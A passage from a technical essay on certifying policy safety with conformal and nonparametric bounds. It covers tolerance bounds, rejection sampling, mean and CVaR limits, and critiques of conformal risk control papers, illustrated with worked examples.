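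This method discards most of the recorded episodes. In the ten-step example, the largest ratio is 357, so the analyst keeps about 28 of 10,000 recorded episodes on average. She needs at least 29 for a finite bound at ε = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, and she gets that many in slightly under half of datasets. For ε = δ = 0.05, she needs at least 59 kept episodes, which takes about 21,000 recorded episodes on average, or about 26,000 for a 95% chance of keeping enough. With twenty steps, the largest ratio is about 127,000, and she would most likely keep none of 10,000 recorded episodes.

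Reducing B to keep more episodes isn't safe. Episodes with ratios above the reduced B would have to be kept with probability greater than 1, which is impossible, so they would be too rare in the kept sample. If they also have high costs, the quantile bound will be too low.

Rejection also discards information. By the rule of thumb based on the mean squared ratio, 10,000 weighted episodes are about as informative as 71 episodes of the target policy, but rejection keeps only 28. Yet for a high quantile, rejection can need less data than the weighted distribution function. If A is the target policy and the ratios are unrelated to cost, about 320 kept episodes give an even chance of showing that A's 95th percentile is at most 20. Getting that many takes about 115,000 recorded episodes, whereas the weighted estimate needed about 920,000.

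This is because nearly all of A's episodes cost 20 or less, so the weighted share of those episodes nearly equals the average of the ratios, which varies widely between datasets. In the kept sample, every episode counts equally, so the shares always add up to 1 and this source of noise disappears.

### Bounds that depend on the starting state

PACOPP's intervals depend on the starting state x, which is useful for a doctor with a particular patient. With confidence 1 − δ, at most a share ε of episodes cost more than the bound U(D, x) for their own starting state. Because this bound varies with x, it is not a confidence limit for a single quantile.

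Suppose 99% of episodes start from easy states with costs uniform between 0 and 10, and the other 1% start from hard states with costs near 100. A good state-dependent bound is close to 10 in the easy states and above 100 in the hard ones. The 95th percentile of cost over all episodes is about 9.6, which no single state's bound estimates.

If the bound is at or below the cost limit d in every state, it certifies the limit, because any episode that costs more than d also costs more than its own bound, and at most a share ε of episodes exceed their bounds. The highest bound over all states is therefore a valid upper limit for the quantile, but it can be far too high. In the example, it is above 100, while ranking the raw costs would give a limit near 10.

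When the bound is above d in only a few states, the analyst can still certify a looser constraint. An episode that costs more than d either exceeds its own bound or starts from a state whose bound is above d, so

P(C > d) ≤ P(C > U(D, X)) + P(U(D, X) > d).

If 2% of starting states have bounds above d, the certified exceedance probability is 7% instead of 5%. The 2% is an estimate and needs its own confidence limit. This limit is comparatively easy to obtain because starting states have the same distribution under both policies, so the analyst can use separate records without weighting or rejection.

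Even when the bound depends on the starting state, its coverage is guaranteed only on average over starting states. In Vovk's spam experiment, the average error rate was 6.7% for messages with few dollar signs and 2.9% for those with many. Vovk proves that if the states are continuous, a method that guarantees 95% coverage in each state for every distribution must produce an infinitely long prediction set with probability at least 95%, so guaranteeing coverage in every state isn't realistic. For separate calibration within groups, he recommends at least about 100 cases in a typical group.

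### Testing a limit fixed in advance

An analyst who has a cost limit d and a permitted exceedance probability ε doesn't need a bound on the quantile at all. She can count the episodes above the limit, as in the earlier check of the chance constraint. If K of n independent episodes cost more than d, she certifies the constraint when

P( Bin(n, ε) ≤ K ) ≤ δ.

If the true exceedance probability is above ε, such a low count is even less likely than it would be at exactly ε, so she certifies a bad policy with probability at most δ.

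This test and the tolerance bound always agree. The 962nd smallest of 1,000 costs is at most 20 exactly when no more than 38 episodes cost more than 20, which is the test's threshold for ε = δ = 0.05. The count K of episodes above 20 also gives the Clopper–Pearson upper limit, which is the largest exceedance probability p for which P(Bin(n, p) ≤ K) is at least δ. The gap between this limit and ε shows by how much the test passes or fails. A typical dataset from A has 30 episodes above 20, which gives an upper limit of just over 4%. For B, a typical count of 400 gives about 43%.

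For records from another policy, the analyst can run the test on the episodes that remain after rejection. With 28 of them, the upper limit on the exceedance probability is about 10% even if no episode exceeds the bound, so the analyst cannot certify a probability of 5% from a sample of this size.

*On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals* (Coppola and Mazo, 2025) argues that three papers on the safety of control systems and robots misuse conformal prediction. The three papers apply Vovk's theorem to runs that are either safe or unsafe, and interpret its confidence level as a statement about the probability of an unsafe run. But the conformal method produces a set of predicted outcomes, which contains either "safe" alone or both "safe" and "unsafe".

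In Coppola and Mazo's example, there are two calibration runs, and the prediction set is "safe" alone unless both runs were unsafe. Vovk's theorem guarantees, for example, that the set covers at least 20% of future runs with confidence 64%. Suppose 90% of runs are unsafe. The set "safe" then covers only 10% of runs, so it falls below 20% every time it appears. The theorem still holds because in 81% of datasets both calibration runs are unsafe, and the set contains both outcomes, which makes it always correct but uninformative. They conclude that the theorem doesn't provide a confidence interval for the failure probability, and recommend binomial intervals such as Clopper–Pearson.

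They are right that the predicted set doesn't estimate the failure probability, but their example doesn't rule out using the set as a test. Suppose the analyst decides in advance to certify a failure probability of at most 80% only if the set contains "safe" alone. When the true probability is 90%, she wrongly certifies the system in 19% of datasets. For any true probability above 80%, the rate of wrong certification is below 36%, as 64% confidence requires. This rule is the binomial test with n = 2 that certifies when K is at most 1. As with any test, every certificate it issues for a system above the 80% limit is wrong.

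The analyst has to fix the theorem's levels before seeing the data. Coppola and Mazo point out that Lin and Bansal, in one of the three papers, let the levels depend on the calibration results. Counting the unsafe runs and computing the Clopper–Pearson limit avoids this problem, because the analyst has to fix only δ in advance.

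## How does a conformal bound become a bound on mean cost or on the worst cases?

A tolerance bound limits how many episodes can be expensive, but not how expensive they can be. It therefore does not bound the mean cost or CVaR, the mean cost of the worst episodes, unless the analyst also knows the maximum possible cost of an episode.

### Why the cap is unavoidable

If one episode of policy B in 100,000 cost 10⁸, the mean would rise from 18 to about 1,018, but only about 1% of datasets of 1,000 episodes would contain such an episode. A 95% upper limit valid for every cost distribution must reach 1,018 in at least 95% of this modified policy's datasets. The other 99% of those datasets, which contain no such episode, look exactly like datasets from B, so the limit must also reach 1,018 in about 95% of B's datasets.

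We can repeat the argument with any number x in place of 1,018. Let p be the probability of the extra disaster and let it cost x/p, so that the modified mean is at least x. A share (1 − p)ⁿ of datasets contains no such disaster. If U(D) is the upper limit and δ its permitted error, then for datasets from B

P( U(D) < x ) ≤ δ / (1 − p)ⁿ.

Since p can be as small as we like, the probability on the left is at most δ for every x. A valid 95% upper limit must therefore be infinite in at least 95% of datasets, however many episodes each contains.

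The 1956 theorem mentioned earlier, from Bahadur and Savage's *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, is more general. According to Chen's (2023) *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*, it covers any family of distributions in which every member has a finite mean, every possible mean occurs, and every mixture of members is also a member. We used such a mixture to add a rare disaster to B. Chen also adapts the theorem to upper limits for nonnegative variables, such as costs. Romano and Wolf respond to the theorem in *Finite Sample Nonparametric Inference and Large Sample Efficiency* by assuming a known finite range, and the bounds below make the same assumption.

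### One quantile and a cap

Let M be the cost cap and U a tolerance bound that at most a share ε of episodes exceed. Every episode below U costs at most U, and every other episode costs at most M. If a share p of episodes exceeds U, the mean is at most (1 − p)U + pM. This grows with p, because M is at least U, and p is at most ε, so

E[C] ≤ (1 − ε)U + εM.

The bound on the mean has the same confidence as the tolerance bound, because it holds for every dataset for which the tolerance bound holds.

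For policy B with ε = 0.05 and U = 27, the mean is at most 0.95 × 27 + 0.05 × 500 = 50.7 if the cap is 500, and at most 27.2 if the cap is 30. Neither bound is low enough to certify a limit of 20, even though B's true mean is 18. With a cap of 500, no value of U could bring the bound down to 20, because the term εM is already 25.

Choosing a different quantile doesn't solve the problem. With a cap of 30, the best quantile for B is the 55th percentile, 19, which gives 0.55 × 19 + 0.45 × 30, or about 24. This calculation uses B's exact percentiles, so more data wouldn't improve it. The formula assigns a cost of U to every episode below U, although B's costs start at 8.

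### All quantiles and a cap

The analyst can avoid this waste by bounding every quantile at once. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality says that, with confidence 1 − δ, the true distribution function F is nowhere more than

η = √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

below the recorded share F̂. For 1,000 episodes and 95% confidence, η is 0.0387. The mean of a cost between 0 and M is the area above its distribution function, so

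E[C] = ∫₀ᴹ (1 − F(x)) dx ≤ ∫₀ᴹ min(1, 1 − F̂(x) + η) dx.

T. W. Anderson proposed integrating a band in this way in 1969. The bound is the average cost of the recorded episodes after replacing the lowest 3.87% of costs with the cap, M. For B, the other 96.13% of episodes contribute about 17.7 to this average. The changed episodes contribute about 19.4 (0.0387 × 500) if the cap is 500, and about 1.2 if it is 30. The upper bound on B's mean cost is therefore about 37 with the cap of 500 and about 18.8 with the cap of 30, so only the lower cap certifies the limit of 20.

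Any cap up to about 60 would be low enough in a typical dataset. With a cap of 500, the analyst would need about 91,000 episodes of B. Lowering the cap is often easier than collecting that much data. For example, the analyst could install a mechanism that ends an episode when its cost reaches 60.

This method also protects the analyst when a sample of policy A happens to include no disasters. From 100 such episodes, the usual interval is about 10 ± 1.1, which misses A's true mean of 24.7. Anderson's upper limit, with a cap of 500, is about 71, which is valid but far above the true mean.

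The integrated limit is never higher than Hoeffding's, which adds ηM to the sample mean without removing the lowest costs. It can be much higher than a limit that uses the observed spread. With a cap of 500, for example, the integrated limit for B is 37, while the empirical Bernstein limit is near 23. A bound designed for the mean is therefore usually better for an analyst who only cares about the mean. When the records come from another policy, the analyst can integrate a reweighted band instead.

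### Quantile risk control and CVaR

Snell, Zollo and colleagues (2022), in *Quantile Risk Control*, extend this idea to any weighted average of quantiles. The mean weights all quantiles equally, and CVaR weights only those in the worst share ε:

CVaR = (1/ε) ∫ q(p) dp, for p from 1 − ε to 1,

where q(p) is the cost quantile at level p. If a function G lies at or below F everywhere, each quantile of G is at least as high as the same quantile of F. Any average of G's quantiles with nonnegative weights is then at least as high as the same average for F. Since all the limits from one band hold together, the analyst can choose among them after seeing the data, which helps if a regulator changes the reporting requirement.

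The cap has a much larger effect on CVaR than on the mean, because CVaR divides by ε. For the worst 5% of B's episodes, the DKW band places 3.87% of all episodes at the cap and takes only the remaining 1.13% from the recorded costs. With a cap of 500, the upper limit on CVaR is about 393, while the true CVaR is 27.5. With fewer than 600 episodes, η is larger than 0.05 and the limit equals the cap.

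Snell and colleagues reduce this problem with a band based on the Berk–Jones statistic, which is narrower than the DKW band near the ends. It uses the Beta distribution of each ranked cost's coverage to give every rank the same small probability of failure, chosen so that the probability that at least one rank fails is δ. With 1,000 recorded episodes, the band's upper bound on the share of episodes that cost more than the largest recorded cost is about 0.7%, compared with 3.87% for DKW. Snell and colleagues also introduce truncated versions, which leave out the ranks that don't affect the chosen quantity.

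The table compares these upper limits for B with 1,000 episodes and 95% confidence. The Berk–Jones figures are approximate.

| Quantity and method | True value | Cap of 500 | Cap of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, from the 95th percentile | 18 | 50.7 | 27.2 |
| Mean, DKW band | 18 | 37 | 18.8 |
| Mean, Berk–Jones band | 18 | 22 | 18.8 |
| CVaR of the worst 5%, DKW band | 27.5 | 393 | 29.5 |
| CVaR of the worst 5%, Berk–Jones band | 27.5 | 90 | 28 |

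No method can get close to 27.5 with a cap of 500. Suppose 0.23% of B's episodes cost 500. The CVaR would be about 49, but 10% of datasets of 1,000 episodes would contain no such episode. By the argument used for the mean, a valid 95% limit must be at least 49 in at least half of the datasets from B itself.

The limits were also loose in experiments by Snell and colleagues on labelling objects in photographs, with losses between 0 and 1. The best upper limit for CVaR, from the truncated Berk–Jones band, averaged 0.419, about twice the actual CVaR of 0.207. The DKW limit was 1.0, the largest possible loss. The actual mean loss was 0.048, compared with a Berk–Jones limit of 0.088 and a limit of 0.055 from a method designed for the mean. These limits include a correction for choosing among many classification thresholds. *Prompt Risk Control* (2023) uses the same framework to choose a prompt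 for a language model, with limits that hold for all candidate prompts together.

### Tighter limits with weaker guarantees

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, use a normal approximation for the one quantity they want, which avoids the looser limit that comes from bounding everything at once. For CVaR, they average the worst recorded costs and add a margin based on the sample's spread. For B with 1,000 episodes, this gives an upper limit of about 27.6, far below the 49 that a guaranteed limit must reach in half of the datasets.

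The limit is so low because the approximation doesn't account for disasters that aren't in the data. If one episode of B in a thousand cost 500, the true CVaR would be about 37, but more than a third of datasets would contain no such episode and would still give a limit near 27.6. Chen and colleagues' theorem for this method holds only as the number of records goes to infinity, although their introduction describes their guarantees as holding for finite samples.

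One experiment tested the method on toxic output from the language model LLaMA 2 7B. A filter was calibrated on 6,000 prompts. One toxicity model stood in for human raters, and a deliberately biased one provided the filter's score. This method and the two methods based on bands all kept CVaR under its target, and this method needed the fewest attempts to produce an acceptable response. However, the experiment was repeated only 15 times for this method, which is too few to check a 95% confidence level.

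Shi, Xi and colleagues (2026) tested it with only 200 calibration cases in *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control*. It kept CVaR under the target in about 84% of 1,000 repetitions on each of three tasks, which they judged a failure. The Berk–Jones method kept CVaR under the target every time but was very conservative.

Their own method bounds the CVaR of a future batch of m cases. The n recorded losses divide the range of possible losses into n + 1 bins, and every way of distributing the m future losses among the bins is equally likely. For each distribution, the method moves every future loss up to the top of its bin and calculates the CVaR. The upper limit is the 1 − δ quantile of the results. With 500 future cases, the method kept the batch's CVaR under the target in 93% to 96% of repetitions. On the photograph task, the average distance from the target was 0.082, compared with 0.325 for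 Berk–Jones.

This is a prediction bound for the batch, not a confidence limit for the underlying distribution. Shi and colleagues claim in Theorem 3.2 that the limit covers the risk of the whole distribution, but in Theorem 3.5 they claim that it covers the risk of the test batch. The counting argument supports the second claim. Policy A is a counterexample to Theorem 3.2 as written. If the batch contains one episode and the chosen quantity is the mean, the method returns the ordinary conformal bound, which for A with 1,000 records is about 19.6, below A's mean of 24.7.

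### Conformal risk control

Instead of bounding a fixed policy's mean, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, adjust a setting until the expected loss is low enough. Let λ be a setting that makes the system more cautious as it increases, and let Lᵢ(λ) be the cost of recorded episode i under that setting. The costs must never rise with λ, must be at most M, and must be at or below the limit d at the most cautious setting. The rule is to choose the smallest λ for which

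( L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + M ) / (n + 1) ≤ d.

If the recorded and future episodes are exchangeable, the next episode's expected cost under the chosen setting λ̂ is at most d. The proof has four steps:

1. Imagine that the analyst also knows how the next episode's cost depends on λ. Let λ* be the smallest setting at which the average of all n + 1 costs is at most d.
2. The value of λ* doesn't depend on the order of the episodes, and the next episode is equally likely to be any of the n + 1. Its expected cost at λ* is therefore their average, which is at most d.
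3. The actual rule uses M in place of the unknown cost. Since M is at least as high, every setting that passes the actual rule would also pass the imaginary one, so λ̂ is at least as cautious as λ*.
4. Costs never rise with caution, so the expected cost at λ̂ is also at most d.

Ordinary conformal prediction is the special case in which the setting is an upper bound on the cost, and the loss is 1 if an episode's cost exceeds the bound and 0 otherwise. With M = 1 and d = α, the rule then selects the usual ranked cost.

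### Why this isn't a confidence bound on the mean

The expectation in this guarantee averages over both the calibration data and the next episode, as Angelopoulos and colleagues state in their textbook. The chosen setting can therefore have a mean cost above d for many calibration datasets, as long as lower means for other datasets compensate.

Suppose the operator of policy A can stop an episode when its cost reaches a cut-off t, and that stopping adds no cost. Each episode then costs C or t, whichever is smaller, so a lower cut-off is more cautious. For t of at least 20, the true mean cost is 9.7 + 0.03t, which meets the limit of 20 if t is at most 343. The table shows the cut-offs that conformal risk control chooses from 1,000 episodes with a cap of 500, assuming the ordinary episodes in the data cost 10 on average.

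| Disasters in the data | Chosen cut-off | True mean cost with that cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 486 | 24.3 |
| 30 | 327 | 19.5 |
| 40 | 248 | 17.1 |

The true mean is above 20 in about 40% of datasets, although its average over datasets is just below 20. The operator has only one dataset and will use the same cut-off for every future episode, so lower means in other datasets don't help her.

With 95% confidence, the integrated DKW band bounds the mean for every cut-off at once, so the operator can choose the highest cut-off whose upper limit on the mean is at most 20. In a typical dataset this cut-off is about 150, which gives a true mean of about 14.2. The confidence guarantee accounts for the difference between 327 and 150 here, although a tighter bound would reduce it.

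Markov's inequality gives a cruder conversion. If the chosen setting's mean cost averages at most 1 over datasets, then that mean cost can exceed 20 in at most 5% of datasets. The operator could therefore run conformal risk control with a limit of 1 instead of 20, but for A this would require stopping almost every episode.

With no setting to adjust, the left side of the rule is a corrected average of the recorded costs. For A, this average is typically about 25.2, but it falls below the true mean of 24.7 in about 44% of datasets, whereas a 95% confidence limit may do so in at most 5%.

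The same variation occurs with real data. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues used conformal risk control with 1,000 calibration images to limit the share of tumour pixels that an image model misses to 10%. Over 1,000 random splits, the missed share averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results follow a bell curve, about 45% of splits exceeded the limit. Some of the variation comes from the limited number of test images.

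The same paper extends the rule to a change of distribution by multiplying each loss by a known, bounded weight. The cap must then be multiplied by the largest weight, which raises it from 500 to about 178,500 in the ten-step example. With 1,000 records, the cap term alone adds about 178 to the average, so the rule cannot satisfy a limit of 20.

### A conformal limit on CVaR

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues left open whether their method could control CVaR. *Conformal Risk Training* (Yeh, Christianson and colleagues, 2025) gives a solution using Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula. CVaR is the minimum over t of the mean of t + max(0, C − t)/ε, so any fixed t gives an upper bound on it. This bound is the mean of a transformed cost that never falls when C rises. The analyst can therefore choose t in advance, transform the costs and the cap, and apply the ordinary rule. Yeh and colleagues recommend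 choosing t on separate data, because the guarantee fails if t depends on the calibration costs.

For B with t = 27 and a cap of 500, the transformed costs average 27.5 and the transformed cap is 9,487. With 1,000 episodes, the corrected average is about 37. This is lower than the 49 that a valid 95% confidence limit must reach in half of the datasets, because its guarantee is weaker. Yeh and colleagues call their bound "certain" rather than "high-probability", meaning it has no error probability δ. But the CVaR they bound is taken over the randomness in both the calibration data and the next episode, so a setting chosen from one dataset can still have a CVaR above the limit.

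They also include the calibration step in training, so that the model learns to perform well after calibration. In their experiments on tumour images and on trading with a storage battery, this gave better average performance than calibrating the model only after training, with the same guarantee.

*Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (2026) uses the same formula for data that arrive one at a time and may change in any way, even adversarially. It adjusts the setting as losses come in, so it can help after deployment but can't certify a policy beforehand from recorded data.

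### Conformal Policy Control

Making a policy more cautious usually changes how often the system takes an action, not what the action costs, and conformal risk control doesn't directly cover this case. It also requires that losses never rise as caution increases. Without this condition, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to the maximum possible loss.

One remedy is to replace each loss with the highest loss at any setting at least as cautious. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this with making only the average loss monotone. The second method gives a lower curve, but its threshold omits the finite-sample correction. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) replaces the monotonicity condition with stability, meaning that removing one record barely changes the chosen setting.

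Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, apply the stability idea to policies. They start with a safe policy π₀, whose expected loss is known to be at most d, and an optimised policy π₁ that may not be safe. A setting β interpolates between them:

π_β(a | x) ∝ min( π₁(a | x), β π₀(a | x) ).

Suppose the safe policy gives a high dose with probability 0.5 and the optimised policy does so with probability 0.9. With β = 1, the formula caps the probability of a high dose at 0.5 and leaves that of a low dose at 0.1. Rescaling these to sum to 1 makes the probability of a high dose 0.83. A β of 0.2 recovers the safe policy, and a β of 1.8 gives the optimised one.

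The method tries values of β from the safest upwards. For each one, it reweights the safe policy's records to represent π_β, includes the unseen next case as a weighted loss equal to the cap, and checks that the weighted average loss is at most d. It stops at the first failure and uses the last value that passed. Prinster and colleagues designed this search because choosing the highest β that looks safe favours policies whose risk the data understate by chance.

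Their theorem guarantees that

E[L] ≤ d + max(d, M − d) · κ,

where L is the next loss, and κ limits the average relative change in β when one calibration record is replaced by another. For a limit of 20 and a cap of 500, a κ of just 0.01 raises the guaranteed limit to 24.8. For a yes-or-no violation with a limit of 0.2, it raises it only to 0.208. The theorem also assumes exact weights, which are too expensive to compute over several rounds of improvement, so the experiments use approximations.

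In one experiment, an algorithm chose which records to learn from in three regression datasets, where an artificial constraint made some choices infeasible. The method kept violations at the 20% target while the prediction error fell, in some cases below the error without the constraint. In another experiment, a small language model proposed sequences for an artificial problem that resembles protein design. Without control, over 80% of the proposals became infeasible. Controlled policies sometimes found slightly better sequences because they wasted fewer evaluations, but the permitted violation rates in those cases were above 60%. Rates that high may be acceptable in a search for molecules, but they wouldn't be for patients.

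A third experiment tested the paper's extension of conformal risk control to losses that can increase as the method becomes more cautious. The method filtered false claims out of medical answers written by a language model. The average share of false claims among those it kept, over 25 random splits, was at or below every target, and it kept at least as many true claims as the competing methods.

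Prinster and colleagues state that the guarantees in *Conformal Policy Control* average over both contexts and calibration data, which they consider natural for deciding whether a policy is safe to deploy across a population. Averaging over contexts fits that decision because the population includes all of them, but averaging over calibration data doesn't, because an operator deploys only the one policy she selected using her own data. The guarantees therefore limit the procedure's average risk across the many operators who might use it, but they don't give any one of them 95% confidence in her policy's mean cost.

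### From a mean back to a tail

An analyst may instead have a confidence limit on the mean and want to know how likely a very high cost is. Since costs can't be negative, Markov's inequality gives

P(C > x) ≤ E[C] / x.

With 1,000 episodes, the normal approximation gave a 95% upper confidence limit of 18.3 for B's mean cost. Dividing this limit by 100 gives a bound on the share of episodes that cost more than 100: at most 18.3%, with the same confidence. For a threshold of 20, the bound is 91.5%, while the true share is 40%.

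Without more information, this bound can't be improved, because a policy that costs 100 in 18.3% of episodes and nothing in the rest also has a mean of 18.3. If the analyst knows that every episode costs at least 8, she can apply the inequality to C − 8, which lowers the bound on the probability of a cost of at least 100 to 10.3/92, or about 11%. Snell and colleagues also call such conversions weak.

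Counting works much better. None of B's episodes costs more than 100, so the count in 1,000 episodes is zero, which gives the limit of about 0.3% calculated earlier.
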